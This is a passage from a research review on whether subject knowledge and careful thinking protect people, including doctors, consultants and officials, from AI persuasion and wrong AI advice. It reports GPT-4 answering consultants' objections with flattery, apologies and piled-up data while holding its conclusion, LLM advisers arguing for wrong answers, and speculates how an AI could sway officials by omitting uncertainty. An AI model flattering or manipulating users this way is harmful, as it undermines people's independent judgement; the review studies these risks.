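People who know a subject should be harder to persuade with a weak argument. So should people who habitually think carefully, because they may notice a gap in an argument even when the subject is unfamiliar. Researchers have measured both traits in members of the public, and other experiments have tested what professionals do when an AI gives them wrong advice in their own field.

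### Knowledge of the issue

In the 2026 expert study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The paper's main text gives only this lead, which is the difference between two effects, so it doesn't show how far the AI moved either group. For example, the AI could have moved less informed people by 15 points and better-informed people by 9, while humans moved them by 8 and 3.6. In that case, knowledge would have cut the AI's effect by 40%. But the leads would be the same if the AI had moved both groups by 14 points and humans had moved them by 7 and 8.6.

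Of the 14 characteristics the team tested, only one other, people's initial opinion, reliably changed the lead. The lead was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 at the 75th, perhaps partly because people who already agree have less room to move. Similarly, in their 2025 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive set-ups moved initial opponents by 26.5 points, compared with 15.9 for participants overall.

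Some smaller experiments suggest that knowledge reduces how much people are persuaded. Writing a story about their own lives changed people's views on science funding mainly if they knew little about the subject, and slanted information about ranked-choice voting had less effect on people who had come across the system before. However, being familiar with a topic takes much less knowledge than being an expert in it.

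Jones and colleagues asked participants to rate their own expertise in physics, logic and probability, the subjects of most questions they discussed with an adviser. People who rated themselves higher answered more accurately, but they were no harder to persuade. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so this mostly compares people with some background to people with none.

Confidence partly protected people who were right, perhaps because they could give better reasons. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the LLM's predicted success in persuading them of a wrong answer fell from 82% to 60%. The LLM would still talk most of the confident people out of a correct answer.

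### Trust in AI, education and earlier arguments

In their conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues measured several characteristics of participants before the conversation. In the second 2026 experiment, the standard conversation had an effect of about 13 points. The table shows how much that effect changed with each standard deviation increase in a characteristic.

| Characteristic | Change in the effect, in points | 95% interval |
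|---|---|---|
| Education | −2.6 | −5.3 to 0.1 |
| Had heard and discussed counterarguments before | −0.7 | −3.5 to 2.1 |
| Had found earlier counterarguments weak | −3.5 | −6.4 to −0.6 |
| Friends and family share the belief | −1.8 | −4.8 to 1.2 |
| Importance of the belief to the person | −2.4 | −5.4 to 0.6 |

More educated people may have changed their views slightly less, but the difference could be due to chance. Prior exposure to counterarguments made no detectable difference, which is surprising if an AI persuades people by telling them things they haven't heard. Perhaps the arguments people meet in ordinary life are much less specific than an LLM's. Prior exposure was also measured crudely, with two questions about what people remembered.

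People who had found earlier counterarguments weak changed their views less. They may have heard only poor arguments until then, or they may tend to find most arguments against their beliefs weak.

Trust in AI had a clearer effect, with each step up a seven-point scale adding 2.1 points to the fall in belief. But *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tested AI persuasion on political topics, found that the effect did not reliably change with people's trust in LLMs, familiarity with them or belief that they were neutral. Being interested in politics or following a wide range of news made no reliable difference either.

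Testing many characteristics also produces false positives. In the second conspiracy experiment, the effect was 8.3 points larger for women than for men, but the other three experiments that used the same method found no such difference. The result for people who had found earlier counterarguments weak comes from a single experiment, so it could also be a false positive.

### Are careful thinkers easier or harder to persuade?

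Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, were harder to persuade. Advisers' success rate fell by 3.9 percentage points with each standard deviation increase in the trait. This result narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of traits tested, but a similar result for changes in confidence remained significant.

Costello and colleagues found that people were easier to persuade when they scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to give up a belief when the evidence goes against it. Among 623 people in the first 2024 conspiracy experiment, each standard deviation increase in the score was associated with a 3.7-point larger effect (interval 0.5 to 7.0).

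Both can be true if careful thinkers respond to the quality of the case. The advisers in the experiments by Jones and colleagues defended a wrong answer in about half of their conversations, while the conspiracy AI mostly used accurate evidence against false beliefs. Suppose careful thinkers accept 70% of sound arguments and 30% of unsound ones, while other people accept 55% of both. If every argument is sound, careful thinkers are easier to persuade (70% against 55%). If half of the arguments are unsound, they accept

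0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%

of them, and are harder to persuade than other people.

The elaboration likelihood model predicts this pattern, and the environmental study by Wood and colleagues found a similar one among better-informed readers. But it is still an inference for AI conversations, because neither team varied the quality of the case and compared its effect on careful and less careful thinkers. Jones and colleagues adjusted for whether the adviser was right, but that does not show whether need for cognition reduced the influence of wrong answers more than that of right ones.

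The two questionnaires also measure different things. One measures enjoyment of hard thinking, which people can use to defend a mistaken belief, and the other measures open-mindedness, or willingness to change one's mind. The evidence on open-mindedness is fairly weak. Participants filled in that questionnaire about 12 days after the conversation, so those who had changed their minds might have described themselves as more open-minded. This is less likely because average scores were about the same in the treatment and control groups, but a Bayesian analysis found almost no more support for a real difference than for none.

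The differences between people were modest. The AI still lowered belief by 12.2 points among people who scored one standard deviation below average in open-mindedness.

### Doctors who get wrong advice

Few members of the public have professional knowledge of the issues in these experiments. The clearest tests of experts come from medicine, where researchers can write cases with a known diagnosis and have an AI suggest the wrong one. Most of these systems gave advice without arguing for it, so the medical experiments show how much experts defer to an AI more than how well they resist one that is trying to persuade them.

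In 2025, researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes each to diagnose six written cases. The physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output, and could consult or ignore recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of them got recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

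According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the errors lowered the average diagnostic reasoning score from about 85% by 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (interval 8.3 to 19.7). The share of cases in which the physician's leading diagnosis was right fell by 18.3 points. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. About 70% of the physicians in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

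The comparison group had correct advice, though, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. It doesn't show that the misled physicians did worse than they would have done alone. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which accuracy was much lower with wrong AI advice than with no advice.

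An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests that experience helps protect people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
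|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the system suggested the wrong category, very experienced radiologists did much better than less experienced ones, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The system gave no argument for its suggestions, so these errors came from radiologists deferring to it or from the suggestion slightly changing how they read an ambiguous image.

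Explanations don't reliably help experts catch mistakes, even though they expose the reasoning to criticism. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In another study, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, although some of the explanations contained errors.

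### When the source seems to support the wrong answer

Experts can also read the sources an AI cites. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an LLM's answer to each one, with its sources. The physicians judged whether each source supported the LLM's answer and could then change their own.

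The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The LLM's help corrected 110 wrong answers and turned 23 right ones into wrong ones. When a physician had been right and the LLM was wrong, the result depended heavily on the sources:

- If no source seemed to support the LLM's answer, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%).
- If at least one source seemed to support it, they kept their correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases (35%).

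In the second situation, specialists who had already recorded the right answer abandoned it about two-thirds of the time. Following the sources was usually sensible, because the LLM was right on 93% of questions where most physicians saw support for its answer, compared with 66% of the rest. But physicians who followed the sources went wrong when a real source appeared to support a wrong answer.

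The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive sources at random. Physicians who had begun to doubt their own answer may have read the sources more generously, and the questions with misleading sources may have been harder. Still, someone who wanted to mislead experts could choose such sources, and checking that the sources exist would not reveal the problem.

### Ignoring good advice

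Experts can also be too hard to persuade. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether access to an LLM helped 50 physicians diagnose written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with the LLM had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

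They may have distrusted the LLM or asked it the wrong questions. Distrust would fit a pattern described in Medical Economics, in which people override algorithmic advice even after learning it is more accurate, and highly trained experts do so most. Experts who discounted all AI advice equally would be safer from a misleading AI but would learn less from an accurate one. Expertise can protect people without this loss only if it helps them tell accurate advice from misleading advice.

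Judges often overrule algorithms too. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, judges in one experiment followed a risk score's recommendations for defendants awaiting trial 70% of the time. That figure overstates the score's influence, because judges would have made many of the same decisions without it. In another experiment, algorithmic advice led participants to change their predictions in only 7% of cases.

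Whether overruling the algorithm is wise depends on the judge. A study of 62 judges found that some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of details such as aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail defendants from other states, although an out-of-state address does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial. Extra information therefore helps only people who know which parts matter.

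### Consultants who push back

An LLM, unlike a risk score, can answer a user's objections. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and looked at what happened when the consultants questioned the model's suggestions.

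GPT-4 first replied with more statistics and analysis to support its original conclusion. If the consultants persisted, its replies contained apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but its conclusion stayed the same. After further questions, its replies used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* warns that large amounts of unrequested data could overwhelm users and lead them to override their expert judgement.

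This was an observational study of what GPT-4 wrote, and Walsh gives no figures for how often the consultants gave in, so it can't show that the data or the flattery persuaded them. It does show a weakness in asking an AI to defend its own answer, because the expert gets more arguments for the same answer and has to check those too. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat, or having a separate AI criticise the first one's answers.

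### Do officials respond to evidence?

Officials have to judge evidence on subjects they may only partly understand. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with leaders from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay for the results of evaluation studies, valued larger studies more, and changed their beliefs when they learned the results. When researchers told mayors about evidence that reminder letters get people to pay their taxes, the chance that a municipality adopted such letters rose by 10 percentage points.

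Those mayors received real findings and acted on them, so evidence can influence officials as well as survey participants. However, in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) found that policymakers gave good news more weight than bad news and paid too little attention to how uncertain a result was.

Neither study involved an AI, so we can only infer that an AI could exploit these habits. For example, it might tell an official that a 20-mile-an-hour limit halved casualties in one small trial, and leave out the margin of error. Every word could be true, and an official who pays little attention to uncertainty would be more impressed than a statistician.

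### What expertise changes for each tactic

A rough calculation shows how much an AI might lose when its listener already knows most of the facts. In the expert study, the AI made about 37 claims per conversation and moved opinion by about 14 points. Suppose an official already knows three quarters of those claims, or can dismiss them. About nine are left, which is two halvings. At the earlier estimate of 2.6 points per halving, the AI would lose

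2 × 2.6 = 5.2 points,

and still move the official by about 9. This assumes that a new fact affects an official as much as it affects a survey participant, which is doubtful, because experts often hold firmer opinions and have counterarguments ready. But it illustrates why knowing most of a subject may not be enough, particularly if the remaining facts are the ones that matter.

The table separates what researchers have measured from what is only a reasonable guess.

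| Tactic | Closest measurement | What expertise probably changes (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Many facts | The AI's lead over humans was 1.6 points smaller among people who knew more about the issue. | Fewer facts are new, and a long list is less impressive. |
| Tailored counterarguments | People who had heard more counterarguments to a conspiracy theory moved about as far as others. | Experts have better reasons, which are harder to rebut, but a sound reply can still expose a gap. |
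| Rapport and flattery | GPT-4 flattered consultants who questioned it, with unknown effect. | Knowledge of a subject gives little protection against liking someone, but it leaves less need to rely on them. |
| Stories | Personal stories changed views on science funding mainly among people who knew little about it. | Experts can tell whether a case is typical or plausible. |
| Moral appeals | No direct measurement in these studies. | Probably little, because technical knowledge doesn't settle which values matter most. |
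| False claims | People who were right and confident resisted wrong answers better, but wrong advice still misled many physicians. | Errors are easier to spot within the expert's own field. |
| Real sources that seem to support a wrong answer | Dermatology physicians kept a correct answer in 8 of 23 such cases. | Experts can notice that a source is weak or beside the point if they have time to read it closely. |

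Most of these advantages apply only within a person's own field. An argument about a speed limit may draw on medicine, traffic engineering, economics and law, so a minister who trained as a doctor can judge the injury figures but may be no better than anyone else with a traffic model. Non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI advice more often than specialists do, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

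People defer to an AI more when its advice is harder to verify, according to the same review. An official with ten minutes before a meeting is in much the same position as someone without the relevant training, because they have to decide before they could find a flaw that takes an hour to spot. An organisation can make up for this by splitting the work, so that a traffic engineer checks the model and an economist checks the costs. But a private conversation between the official and an AI leaves those colleagues out.
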